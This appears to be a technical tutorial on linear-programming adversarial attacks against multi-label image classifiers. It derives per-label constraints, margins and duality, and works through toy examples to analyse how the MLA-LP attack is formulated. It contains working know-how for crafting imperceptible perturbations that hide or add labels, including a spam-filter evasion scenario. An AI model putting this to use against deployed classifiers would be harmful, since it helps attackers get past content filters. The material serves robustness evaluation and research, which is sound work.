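# Linear programming attacks on multi-label image classifiers

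## Multi-label classifiers, perturbations and the Jacobian

A multi-label image classifier is a neural network that gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each label on a fixed list, such as yes for "person" and "car" but no for "sheep". An adversarial attack changes the image's pixels slightly, ideally by too little for a person to notice, so that some answers change even though the picture still shows the same things. Keeping other answers unchanged is often just as important to the attacker. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes a spammer who wants a filter to classify a spam image as harmless while a recommendation system still labels it as scenery and shows it to people who like landscapes. The same technique could protect people by stopping software from inferring private attributes from their data.

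Linear programming is one way to compute such a change. It minimizes a linear quantity subject to a set of linear conditions. A neural network isn't linear, so the attack replaces it with a linear approximation that holds near the image, solves the resulting linear program and tests the solution on the real network.

### From pixels to labels

The input to the network is a list of numbers, x. For a colour image of 448 by 448 pixels, x has 602,112 values, three per pixel, each scaled here to between 0 and 1. For each label i, the network computes a logit, zᵢ(x), which is a raw number that may be positive or negative. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1, which users read as the model's confidence in the label. A label counts as present if its score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Since σ(0) = 0.5, a label is present at that threshold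 exactly when its logit is zero or above.

A diagram in van Thiel's *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget* shows three logits of −1.38, 1.58 and 0.89. Their scores are 0.20, 0.83 and 0.71, so the classifier reports two of the three labels. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) instead uses outputs between −1 and 1 with a threshold of 0, which changes only the notation.

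An ordinary classifier picks the one label with the highest score, so with n labels it has n possible outputs. A multi-label classifier has 2^n, because each label can be on or off regardless of the others. For the 20 object types in VOC2012, a standard collection of test photographs, there are about a million possible patterns, as Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *JMA*. For the 80 labels in the larger COCO collection, there are about 10^24.

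In a single-label classifier the scores sum to 1, so raising one lowers the rest, which is usually what the attacker wants. Multi-label scores don't have to sum to 1, but all the logits come from the same network, so a change aimed at one label can move others in ways that Tondi and colleagues call unpredictable.

### Perturbations, norms and access

A perturbation r is a list of changes, one per pixel value, and the attacked image is x + r. Every entry of x + r must be between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. A flip is a change in the classifier's answer for one label, either up (absent to present) or down (present to absent).

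The attacks covered here measure the size of r in two main ways. The maximum norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can differ greatly. If one value out of 602,112 changes from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. If every value changes by 0.05, the maximum norm is 0.05, while the Euclidean norm is 0.05 × √602,112, or about 38.8. A tight limit on the maximum norm therefore rules out a strong change to any value, but still allows a faint change to all of them. Both norms only approximate what a person would notice.

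To compute r by linear programming, the evaluator needs the network's derivatives, and so in practice needs the model itself, which is called white-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. It concedes that this is a very strong assumption. Evaluators make it mainly to test a system against the worst-case adversary.

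In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit images and look at the output. *MLA-CoE* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used only the classifier's yes-or-no answers and allowed up to 10,000 queries to hide a single label. It succeeded on between 66% and 91% of the images, depending on the classifier and the dataset. Someone who owns the model can get far more information with far less effort.

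### The Jacobian

That information is the Jacobian, J, a table of derivatives with one row per label and one column per pixel value:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂zᵢ(x) / ∂xⱼ

Entry (i, j) of the Jacobian is the rate at which logit i changes as pixel value j increases, with the other pixel values held fixed. For 20 labels and a 448 by 448 RGB image, the Jacobian has about 12 million entries. Its entries differ from image to image.

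Filling the table takes less work than its size suggests, because backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks, computes a full row at once. The network first runs forward on the image, and the computer stores the intermediate values. A backward pass then starts from one logit and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. This pass gives the derivatives of that logit with respect to every pixel value, which make up one row of J.

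*A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) reports that a backward pass takes at most four times as many operations as evaluating the function. Computing twenty rows therefore takes at most as many operations as running the network eighty times. Working forward from each input would take 602,112 passes. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives the general rule that the backward direction performs better when a function has far fewer outputs than inputs. The drawback is that the computer has to keep all the values from the forward run in memory, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes.

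A toy case shows what a row is good for. Take a "network" with one label and two pixel values whose logit is

z = 4x₁² − 2x₂ + 0.4.

At the image x = (0.5, 0.4) the logit is 0.6 and the label is present. The logit's derivative is 8x₁ with respect to x₁, which equals 4 here, and −2 with respect to x₂. So the Jacobian is the single row (4, −2), and the linear approximation to the change in the logit under a perturbation r is 4r₁ − 2r₂.

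Darkening the first pixel value by 0.01 and brightening the second by 0.01 gives a predicted logit change of −0.06, from 0.6 to 0.54. The true logit is 0.5404. When both changes are ten times larger, the Jacobian row predicts a fall of 0.6, to exactly 0, but the true logit is 0.04, so the classifier still predicts the label. The row correctly predicts that the changes lower the logit, but removing the label takes slightly larger changes than it predicts.

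With several labels, the same calculation applies to each row of the Jacobian J, and together these give z(x + r) ≈ z(x) + Jr. This is the first-order approximation, and the attack problem built on it is called the linearised problem.

### Linear programmes

A linear programme is the problem of minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. "Linear" means that each variable is only multiplied by a constant and added to the others, with no squares or products of variables.

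The toy network supplies an example with two variables. Let a be the amount by which the attacker darkens the first pixel value, and b the amount by which the attacker brightens the second. The row predicts that the logit falls by 4a + 2b. Suppose a may not exceed 0.1 and b may not exceed 0.2, and the attacker wants the least total change that brings the predicted logit down to 0:

minimise a + b
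subject to 4a + 2b ≥ 0.6, 0 ≤ a ≤ 0.1, 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.2.

The permitted pairs (a, b) form a triangle with corners at (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.2). A linear function always reaches its minimum over a triangle at a corner. The total a + b at these corners is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, so the best choice is a = b = 0.1.

The same geometry applies with 602,112 variables. If no small adjustment can improve a solution, no other solution is better. If the inequalities contradict each other, a solver can prove that no solution exists.

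### The attack problem

The general problem now fits in a sentence: find the smallest r such that the classifier's answers at x + r match the target pattern. Writing H for the function that turns an image into its list of yes-or-no answers, this is

minimise ‖r‖ subject to H(x + r) = target pattern, 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1,

where the first condition covers only the labels that the attacker has specified.

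Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced this formulation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for ordinary classifiers, with one target class and the Euclidean norm. They called the exact computation "a hard problem" and approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss, which grows as the output gets further from the target class. They then searched for a weight at which the image changed class.

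Even so, perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel brought two of their handwritten-digit classifiers to zero accuracy. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong left about half of the digits correctly classified. Harmful perturbations are evidently rare among all possible ones, so an attacker has to compute them rather than rely on chance.

Song and colleagues extended the problem to multiple labels. They replaced the single target class with a set of labels to flip and a set to hold fixed, and left any others free. ML-CW, one of their two methods for the classification problem, keeps the weighted-sum idea. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020) turned the task into a linear programme in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming* and named the attack MLA-LP.

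The condition on H makes the exact problem hard. The images that produce a given pattern of labels form a region that can curve and fold, unlike the triangle above. A search that reduces the size of r step by step may therefore stop at a perturbation that no small change improves, even though a much smaller perturbation exists elsewhere.

Verifying the properties of neural networks is also hard in theory. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Reluplex* (2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method handles every case in a reasonable time. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains why. If every ReLU is fixed as either active or inactive, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which is easy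 to deal with, but each ReLU doubles the number of combinations to consider. Even the small aircraft-advisory networks tested in that work had 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2^300 combinations.

Replacing z(x + r) with the linear approximation z(x) + Jr removes the need to consider different combinations of active and inactive units in a ReLU network, because every unit is held in the state it has at the original image. The requirement on each label then becomes a single linear inequality in r. Twenty labels have about a million possible patterns, but any one pattern needs only twenty inequalities. The limits on pixel values are already linear, so minimising the maximum norm of r can be written as a linear programme. The solver finds the best perturbation for the approximation, so the evaluator has to run the network on x + r to check whether it works on the real network.

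### Measuring the outcome

The simplest measure of an attack is the number of flips, which suits an attacker who wants to disrupt as many answers as possible. Van Thiel studies that case, with a limit on the maximum norm. The count is no use to an attacker who wants a particular pattern, because it treats wanted and unwanted flips alike.

The exact success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack produces the whole target pattern. Tondi and colleagues count an attack as failed if even one label out of twenty is wrong.

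Less strict measures can make an attack look much more successful than it is. In one experiment, Song and colleagues asked for two flips and eighteen unchanged labels per image. A one-step gradient method failed on 90% of the requested flips and changed under 1% of the labels that were meant to stay the same. Pooled over all twenty labels, about 90% of the classifier's answers matched the target, but an unaltered image would have scored about the same. Definitions of success also differ between papers. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful once the number of labels shown reaches a set total, whichever labels they are.

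Distortion is the size of the perturbation, measured by either norm or by the root mean square deviation, which is the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. This division makes distortions comparable across images of different sizes, but the pixel scale also differs between papers. Song and colleagues use values from 0 to 255, so their figure of 5.93 for the one-step method corresponds to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tondi and colleagues use the 0-to-1 scale and label the quantity "MSE", for mean square error, although their formula gives the root mean square.

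Average distortion can mislead when it covers only successful attacks, because an attack that works only on the easiest images will seem to need little distortion. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, a rival method had slightly smaller norms than theirs but succeeded on 14% of the images, compared with 66% for theirs.

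## Writing a target label pattern as linear constraints

To target a particular pattern, an evaluator first has to decide what should happen to every label. Song and colleagues sort the labels into three sets. Set A holds the labels to flip, set B holds the guarded labels, which must keep their current answers, and set C holds the rest, which may change or not. A must contain at least one label and cannot share any with B. Each label has only two possible answers, so putting it in A determines the answer the attack has to produce. With 20 labels, there are about 3.5 billion ways to fill the three sets for a single image.

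Song and colleagues defined a flip relative to the true labels and attacked only images on which the classifier had every label right. On other images, it is safer to define a flip relative to the classifier's current predictions. If a photograph shows a car that the classifier misses, and the tester's target changes "car" from present to absent, the unaltered image already meets the target. The attack then gets credit for a flip it didn't cause.

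Free labels make the problem easier because they add no constraints, and the evaluator can skip their rows of the Jacobian, which saves a backward pass for each. However, the predicted labels may become inconsistent with each other. In an example from *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024), an attack removes "bicycle" but fails to remove "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" at perturbation limits below 0.2. An attacker who wants no sign of the bicycle in the output should put all three labels in A.

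### The standard test patterns

Papers on multi-label attacks mostly draw on the same few patterns:

| Pattern | Labels to flip | Guarded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one | One present label | All others |
| Hide all | Every present label | Every absent label |
| Flip one of each | One present and one absent label | All others |
| Flip all | Every label | None |
| Show many | As many absent labels as possible | Every present label |

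Hiding one label tests whether an attacker can make the classifier miss a single object without changing the other labels. Testers use images with at least two labels so that at least one remains. Song and colleagues ran this test with a fixed label, removing "person", the most common label in their data, from 100 images. They also ran the reverse test, adding "sheep", the rarest label, to 100 images that didn't have it, to see whether the classifier could be made to report an object that isn't there.

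To flip one present and one absent label in a 20-label classifier, the perturbation has to push the present label's logit below the threshold and the absent label's logit above it, while keeping each of the other 18 on its current side. Song and colleagues tried this on 1,000 images per dataset, picking both labels at random.

Hiding all labels makes the classifier report an empty scene. This is often not much harder than hiding one label. The images that Liu and colleagues attacked averaged between 1.2 and 1.6 labels, depending on the dataset. On images like these, hiding everything typically means flipping one or two labels, and nearly all the other conditions keep absent labels from appearing.

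Flipping all labels has no guards. On a typical photograph with 20 possible labels, it means switching one or two off and 18 or 19 on. Few attackers would want this result, but the test shows how far a classifier's answers can be pushed from the truth. Flipping all labels is also hard. *A comprehensive transplanting of black box adversarial attacks* (2025) adapted black-box attacks on ordinary classifiers to multi-label ones. Most of the adapted attacks hid all labels more than 60% of the time on one classifier and more than 30% on another. They generally performed well, except at flipping all labels.

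Liu and colleagues introduced the pattern of showing many labels to test whether an attacker can flood the output with false detections. Success depends on how many labels appear, and for VOC2007, a set of photographs with 20 possible labels, the required totals were 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 and 20. A required total doesn't translate into one condition per label. Nine labels can be chosen from 20 in 167,960 ways, and each choice gives a different set of conditions. Liu and colleagues avoid choosing by giving every attack the target "all labels present" and then counting how many appear. For a linear programme, this target is stricter than the goal, since it requires all 20 labels even where nine would be enough.

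### One inequality per label

For each label in A or B, let sᵢ be +1 if the label should be present after the attack and −1 if it should be absent. With a threshold of 0.5, the label is on the correct side when its logit has the same sign as sᵢ:

sᵢ zᵢ(x + r) ≥ 0.

Let Jᵢ stand for row i of the Jacobian. Replacing the logit with its first-order approximation gives

sᵢ (zᵢ(x) + Jᵢr) ≥ 0.

This is a linear inequality in r, and it covers four cases:

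- To switch off a present label, Jᵢr ≤ −zᵢ. The logit must fall by at least its current value.
- To switch on an absent label, Jᵢr ≥ −zᵢ. Here zᵢ is negative, so the logit must rise by at least |zᵢ|.
- To guard a present label, Jᵢr ≥ −zᵢ. The logit may fall, but by no more than its current value.
- To guard an absent label, Jᵢr ≤ −zᵢ. The logit may rise, but by no more than |zᵢ|.

Switching a label off and guarding an absent label lead to the same inequality, because in both cases the label should end up absent. They differ in the sign of zᵢ. When guarding a label, r = 0 already satisfies the inequality, which only limits how far the label's score can move, whereas when switching a label off, r = 0 violates it.

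The three logits in van Thiel's diagram, −1.38, 1.58 and 0.89, can serve as an example. Suppose the attacker wants to switch on the label at −1.38, switch off the one at 1.58 and guard the one at 0.89. The constraints are

J₁r ≥ 1.38
J₂r ≤ −1.58
J₃r ≥ −0.89.

Deleting the last line would free the third label.

Tondi and colleagues derive the same inequalities from a more general formulation, which compares the target pattern with every other pattern the classifier could output. Every combination of labels is allowed, so they can check each label separately and reduce the comparisons to one inequality per label.

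Some classifiers use a threshold other than 0.5, or a different one for each label. A threshold τ on the score corresponds to a threshold of ln(τ/(1 − τ)) on the logit, so a score threshold of 0.8 becomes a logit threshold of about 1.39. Subtracting the logit threshold from zᵢ at the start leaves the rest of the derivation unchanged.

### The safety margin

These inequalities let a label stop exactly at the threshold, and the smallest perturbation will usually leave at least one label there, since going further costs more. This is a problem for switching labels off, because a label with a logit of exactly 0 counts as present. It is also a problem for any flip if the linear approximation is slightly wrong. The usual remedy is a margin m, a small positive number that says how far past the threshold the predicted logit has to go:

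sᵢ (zᵢ(x) + Jᵢr) ≥ m.

Tondi and colleagues describe a similar "confidence parameter" in ML-CW, the gradient-descent attack.

In the toy network from the previous section, changing both pixel values by 0.1 brought the predicted logit to 0 but left the true one at 0.04, so the label stayed on. With a margin of 0.05, both changes grow to about 0.108. The predicted logit is then −0.05 and the true one is about −0.003, just low enough to turn the label off.

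Results from Song and colleagues suggest that margins matter on real networks too. Their version of ML-CW penalises a label only while it is on the wrong side of the threshold. When they used it to remove "person" or add "sheep", the attacked label's average score ended close to 0.5, and 7% and 8% of the flips failed, respectively. Another of their attacks, which ranks labels against each other instead of using thresholds, pushed "person" far below 0.5 and removed it every time, but its perturbations were more than three times as large.

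The proportional increase in the required logit change due to a margin depends on the label's initial score. A margin of 1 in the logit means a final score of at least 0.73 for a label that should be present, or at most 0.27 for one that should be absent. To remove a label with a score of 0.99, the logit must fall by 5.60 instead of 4.60. For a label with a score of 0.6, it must fall by 1.41 instead of 0.41, more than three times as much.

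If a guarded label has a score of 0.6, a margin of 1 forces the attack to raise the label's logit by about 0.59, even though the label was supposed to stay as it was. Giving each guard a margin no larger than the label's current distance from the threshold avoids this.

### Linearising the logit, the score or the loss

So far the derivation has used logits, but an evaluator could apply the first-order approximation to the scores instead, as Song and colleagues do when they adapt their constraints to a network with a sigmoid output. An evaluator could also linearise a loss for each label. The standard choice is cross-entropy, which equals −ln(p) if the target is "present" and −ln(1 − p) if the target is "absent", where p is the label's score. The constraint then requires the loss not to exceed its value at the threshold, which is ln 2, or about 0.69.

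All three versions use the same direction in pixel space. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score is p(1 − p) times the Jacobian row Jᵢ. The gradient of the loss is p times Jᵢ if the target is "absent" and −(1 − p) times Jᵢ if it is "present". Van Thiel similarly notes that the gradient of a loss summed over all labels is a sum of the labels' own gradients, each weighted by the slope of the loss at that label's score.

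Dividing each constraint by its multiplier turns it back into a condition on Jᵢr, the predicted change in the logit. The three conditions differ only in how large a change they require or permit. With a single label, this difference affects only the length of the perturbation, but with several labels it can also change the direction, because it affects the balance between them.

The following figures are calculated from the formulas for the sigmoid and the cross-entropy loss, not measured experimentally, under the assumption that the logits change linearly. They therefore leave out any curvature in the network itself.

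To switch off a present label with a score of 0.99, the attacker has to lower its logit from ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60, to 0.

Linearising the score gives a very different estimate of how far the logit must fall. The score has to drop by 0.49 to reach 0.5, and its slope at the starting point is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 per unit of logit, so the estimate is 0.49/0.0099, or about 49.5.

With cross-entropy, the loss towards "absent" has to fall by 3.91, from −ln(0.01) = 4.61 to 0.69. Its slope with respect to the logit is 0.99, so the logit has to fall by 3.95. That leaves the logit at 0.64 and the score at about 0.66, so the label is still on.

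A guarded absent label with a score of 0.01 has a logit of −4.60, so the logit can rise by 4.60 before the answer changes. The linearised score permits a logit rise of 49.5, by the same division as before. The loss towards "absent" is 0.01 and may rise by 0.68, but its slope is 0.01, so the linearised loss permits a logit rise of 68.3.

| Linearised quantity | Required fall, score 0.99 to be switched off | Permitted rise, guarded score 0.01 |
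|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Score | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 3.95 | 68.3 |

The errors for the score come from the sigmoid's saturation. The sigmoid is almost flat near 0 and 1 and steepest in the middle, where its slope is 0.25, about 25 times the slope at 0.99. A linear approximation made at 0.99 treats the curve as almost flat all the way to the threshold, so it overestimates how far the logit must move to flip the label. This is dangerous for a guarded label, which can flip much sooner than the approximation predicts.

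The cross-entropy loss, by contrast, is a convex function of the logit, so it gets steeper as the logit moves away from the target answer. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so the linearised loss is never higher than the true loss. As the logit of the label at 0.99 falls to the threshold, the slope of the loss drops from 0.99 to 0.5, and the true loss falls more slowly than the linear estimate. As the guarded label moves to the threshold, the slope rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and the true loss grows much faster than the linear estimate. The linearised loss is too low in both cases, which makes the constraint too lenient.

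Repeating the linearisation at the new point doesn't quite solve this. Without a margin, the score of the label to be switched off goes from 0.99 to 0.66, then to 0.52 and then to 0.5003, approaching the threshold but never crossing it. A small margin fixes the problem for flips but helps much less with guards. Requiring a final logit of −1 instead of 0 lowers the permitted loss from 0.69 to 0.31, but the linearised guard still lets the logit rise by about 30.

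The two kinds of error can also combine. Suppose every perturbation that lowers the logit of the label to be switched off raises the guarded logit by a fifth as much. With linearised logits, the attack lowers the first logit by 4.60 and raises the guarded one by 0.92, to a score of about 0.02, and both labels end up as intended. With linearised scores, the attack lowers the first logit by 49.5 and raises the guarded one by 9.9. The guard constraint allows this because the linearised score is only 0.11, but the true score is above 0.99. With linearised cross-entropy, the guarded label stays absent, but the change is too small to switch off the other label.

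At very high confidence, linearising the score can fail completely. At a logit of 20, the score is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computed slope is then 0, as is every entry in the label's row, so no perturbation can satisfy the constraint and the solver reports that the pattern is impossible. Tondi and colleagues warn that methods working on scores are more prone to vanishing gradients than methods working on logits. ML-DP, the least-squares attack, works on scores. It produced the largest perturbations of the six attacks that Song and colleagues compared. They attribute this to the difficulty of satisfying many constraints at once, but overshooting on confident labels could also contribute.

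Linearising the logits avoids all of these errors without extra computation. If the software returns only scores, an evaluator can usually recover the logit from a score p as ln(p/(1 − p)), and the logit's derivatives by dividing the score's derivatives by p(1 − p), unless rounding has turned the score into 0 or 1.

### Which loss MLA-LP uses

How far this criticism applies to MLA-LP depends on which loss the attack uses. Zhou and colleagues say in their abstract that they constrain changes in the "label loss", but that term could mean several things, and later descriptions of the attack conflict.

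Liu and colleagues write the constraint as a single inequality on a loss that they don't name. If that loss were the cross-entropy summed over all labels, the attack would often do nothing. Suppose a 20-label classifier gives 0.99 to one present label, which the attacker wants to switch off, and 0.01 to each of 19 absent labels, which the attacker wants to keep off. The total loss towards this target is about 4.8, well below the 13.9 (20 × 0.69) it would be with every label at the 0.5 threshold. The unaltered image therefore already satisfies the inequality, and the smallest perturbation is zero. An attack that can hide single labels more likely uses one inequality per label.

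Van Thiel describes one row per label, but takes "loss" to mean the plain difference between the score and the target. Under that reading, MLA-LP linearises the scores, and the label at 0.99 would require a fall of 49.5. If the loss is cross-entropy for each label, the required fall is 3.95. Tondi and colleagues say the attack works on scores and limits the loss, which fits either reading.

They also say that using the loss makes MLA-LP disturb the other labels less than ML-DP does. If the loss is cross-entropy, this can't be because it constrains those labels more strictly, since its constraint for the absent label at 0.01 is looser than the score's. More likely, the loss requires much smaller changes for the flips, and a smaller perturbation affects the other labels less. The two attacks also use different norms and solvers, so the loss may not be the reason at all.

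The descriptions don't make clear which loss the original attack used, so anyone running an implementation of MLA-LP or assessing its results should check how the code computes the right-hand side of each constraint.

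## Finding the smallest perturbation by linear programming

MLA-LP finds the smallest r that meets the label constraints, measured by the maximum norm. This norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel, so it isn't linear. To make the objective linear, MLA-LP adds a variable t and requires every pixel change to lie between −t and t. Then t is at least as large as the largest absolute change, and minimising t makes the two equal.

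To keep the notation short, let aᵢ = sᵢJᵢ and bᵢ = m − sᵢzᵢ for each label in A or B, where sᵢ (+1 for present, −1 for absent) and the margin m are the same as before. The label constraint then reads aᵢ · r ≥ bᵢ. For a flip, bᵢ is positive and gives the distance that the logit has to travel. For a guarded label, bᵢ is zero or negative, and its size is the room that the logit has left. The whole linear programme is

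minimise t
subject to −t ≤ rⱼ ≤ t for every pixel value j,
aᵢ · r ≥ bᵢ for every label i in A or B,
−xⱼ ≤ rⱼ ≤ 1 − xⱼ for every pixel value j.

The last line keeps every entry of x + r between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues' published version of MLA-LP omits it and has a condition on the loss in place of the label constraints. Tondi and colleagues also omit the pixel limits when deriving JMA, assuming that a small perturbation will respect them, and then clip any value outside the range to 0 or 1. Clipping can undo part of the attack, as an example below shows. Including the limits adds little computation, because each one involves a single variable and solvers handle such bounds efficiently.

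### A single constraint

When there is only one label constraint and no pixel limit binds, the smallest perturbation can be found without a solver. The perturbation r must satisfy g · r ≤ −b, where g is the gradient of the quantity the attacker wants to lower and b is the required decrease. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) solve this problem with a short duality argument in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*.

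Suppose no pixel value changes by more than t. Pixel value j can then lower g · r by at most |gⱼ|t, so all of them together can lower it by at most t‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. The required fall is b, so t must be at least b/‖g‖₁. The perturbation

r = −(b/‖g‖₁) sign(g)

reaches this bound exactly. It raises every pixel value whose derivative is negative and lowers every one whose derivative is positive, all by the same amount. For g = (4, 2, −2, 0) and b = 2, ‖g‖₁ is 8 and the solution is (−0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0).

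In the general solution that Balda and colleagues print for this problem, one exponent is too low by 1. Under the maximum norm, their formula therefore gives −b sign(g) without dividing by ‖g‖₁, which in this example would change the pixel values by 2 instead of 0.25. Their separate theorem on the minimum perturbation size gives the correct value, b/‖g‖₁.

The solution points in the same direction as the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient. That method uses a fixed step length, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.3 for every image, whereas the formula above gives the length needed. Balda and colleagues show that the sign step also solves the reverse problem, which is to lower the linearised loss as far as possible while keeping the maximum norm within a given limit.

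The division by ‖g‖₁ explains why the required changes can be so small on real images. If the derivatives of a logit averaged 0.001 in absolute value over 602,112 pixel values, ‖g‖₁ would be about 602. Lowering the logit by 4.6, enough to switch off a label with a score of 0.99, would take a change of 0.0076 per pixel value, or about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

### A four-pixel example

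With several constraints, the gradients of different labels can pull the same pixel value in opposite directions. Take an image with four pixel values, all equal to 0.5, and a classifier with three labels:

| Label | Logit | Jacobian row | Goal | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | (4, 2, −2, 0) | Switch off | 4r₁ + 2r₂ − 2r₃ ≤ −2 |
| Car | −1 | (0, 2, 2, 2) | Switch on | 2r₂ + 2r₃ + 2r₄ ≥ 1 |
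| Dog | −0.5 | (0, 0, 1, 2) | Keep off | r₃ + 2r₄ ≤ 0.5 |

The margin is zero for now. Adding the constraints one at a time gives these solutions:

| Constraints | r | t | Predicted logits (person, car, dog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | (−0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0, −1, −0.25 |
| Person and car | (−0.3, −0.1, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.4 |
| Person, car and dog | (−5/14, 1/14, 5/14, 1/14) | 5/14, or about 0.357 | 0, 0, 0 |

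Lowering the second pixel value helps remove the person but makes it harder to add the car. When the attack must do both, the second value falls by only 0.1, and the fourth rises by 0.3 to help add the car. The rise in the fourth value also increases the dog's logit. Together with the change in the third value, it adds 0.9 to that logit, so the classifier reports a dog that isn't in the image.

The guard prevents this by limiting the fourth value's rise to 1/14. The second value then has to rise to make up the loss for the car, which works against removing the person. The first and third values have to change more to compensate, and this raises t from 0.3 to 0.357.

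Papers on other multi-label attacks describe the same conflict. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) notes that constraining only the target labels can change many other labels by accident, while also holding all the others fixed leaves fewer possible perturbations. According to *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks*, adding a loss to keep the remaining labels fixed produces gradients that point in strongly opposed directions, which weakens the attack. In the four-pixel example, the direction that switches the car on is (0, 2, 2, 2) and the one that keeps the dog off is (0, 0, −1, −2). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.77, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

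The pixel limits haven't mattered so far, because a value of 0.5 can move by up to 0.5 either way. If the first pixel value is 0.3 instead, it can fall by no more than 0.3. Solving without this limit and then clipping the result gives r = (−0.3, 1/14, 5/14, 1/14). The logit for "person" falls by only 1.77, to 0.23, and the classifier still reports a person. With the limit in the programme, the solver compensates by changing the other pixel values, and the solution becomes about r = (−0.3, 0.033, 0.433, 0.033), which meets all three constraints with t = 0.433.

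### One loss constraint or one per label

If the "loss" in MLA-LP were a single total over all labels, the attack could leave the image unchanged, as the previous section showed. Even when the total must fall, it gives only one row, so the closed-form solution above applies and can miss the target pattern, as it does in the four-pixel example.

The cross-entropy loss towards the target pattern, summed over the three labels, is 3.91 for the unaltered image and would be 2.08 with all three scores at 0.5, so it has to fall by 1.83. The absolute values of its gradient add up to 7.38, which gives t = 1.83/7.38, or about 0.249, and r = (−0.249, −0.249, 0.249, 0.249). The linearised loss meets the limit of 2.08, but all three labels end up wrong, with logits of 0.01 for the person, −0.50 for the car and 0.25 for the dog. This can happen because the limit applies only to the sum, so a large improvement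 on one label can offset a failure on another.

No step along the sign of this gradient, however long, can reach the pattern, because switching on the car label requires t to be at least 0.5, while the constraint on the dog label limits t to 0.167. The linear programme with one row per label reaches the pattern with t = 0.357.

It is unclear from the published descriptions which version MLA-LP uses. Liu and colleagues write the loss with the same symbol as in the fast gradient sign method, where the loss has to be a single number and its gradient is therefore a single row.

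Other details also suggest one row per label. Liu and colleagues say MLA-LP is meant to change the target labels' confidence strongly while changing the other labels' confidence as little as possible, and a constraint on a single total can't enforce that. Van Thiel, who describes one row per label, says that the attack uses a linear programming engine and cites MOSEK, a commercial solver. With a single row, one backward pass and a division would give the answer, so the attack wouldn't need a solver.

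Zhou and colleagues say they turned the problem into a linear programme to reduce computing time. Even so, Liu and colleagues, who include one of the developers of MLA-LP, used it to attack only 200 images per dataset because of limited computing resources, compared with up to 1,000 for the other eight attacks.

None of this is conclusive, but an evaluator who has the code can count the rows that it passes to the solver.

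### The dual problem and the multipliers

The duality argument for one constraint extends to several. Choose a non-negative weight λᵢ for each label constraint, multiply each constraint by its weight and add the results. Every r that satisfies the separate constraints also satisfies the combined one:

w · r ≥ Σλᵢbᵢ, where w = Σλᵢaᵢ.

If no pixel value changes by more than t, the left side is at most t‖w‖₁. Scaling the weights so that ‖w‖₁ is no more than 1 gives

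t ≥ Σλᵢbᵢ.

Any such choice of weights therefore proves that the perturbation can't be smaller than a certain size. Finding the weights that prove the most is the dual problem:

maximise Σλᵢbᵢ
subject to ‖Σλᵢaᵢ‖₁ ≤ 1 and λᵢ ≥ 0 for every label i in A or B.

A basic theorem of linear programming guarantees that if the original problem has a solution, the best bound equals the smallest possible t. The weights that achieve this bound are the multipliers. This form of the dual assumes that no pixel limit affects the solution. Limits that do affect it would add their own multipliers.

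For the four-pixel example, the three directions are (−4, −2, 2, 0) for the person, (0, 2, 2, 2) for the car and (0, 0, −1, −2) for the dog. They add up to (−4, 0, 3, 0), whose absolute values sum to 7. Giving each constraint a weight of 1/7 therefore satisfies the dual condition, and the bound is

t ≥ (2 + 1 − 0.5)/7 = 5/14.

The perturbation in the table has exactly this size, so it is optimal. An evaluator can check any claimed solution in the same way, without trusting the solver, by confirming that r meets the constraints and that the multipliers give a lower bound equal to t.

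The multipliers also measure how sensitive t is to each requirement. Raising bᵢ by a small amount δ raises t by λᵢδ, provided the change is too small to alter which constraints hold exactly. In the example, allowing the dog's logit to rise by another 0.1 would lower t by 0.1/7, or about 0.014. t keeps falling at this rate until the permitted rise reaches 0.9, where t is 0.3 and the guard no longer has any effect. If the dog's logit started at the threshold, with no room to rise, t would be 3/7, or about 0.429.

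With zero margin, the solution in the table narrowly fails because the person and the dog both finish with a logit of exactly 0, which still counts as present. Repeating the calculation with a margin of 0.1 on all three labels raises t by 0.3/7, to exactly 0.4. The solution is then (−0.4, 0.15, 0.4, 0), which gives the person and the dog logits of −0.1 and the car a logit of 0.1.

Removing a guard whose multiplier is zero wouldn't reduce t. A large multiplier means that keeping the guard's label unchanged requires a larger perturbation. If the tester doesn't mind whether that label changes, moving it to the free set may be the easiest way to get a smaller perturbation.

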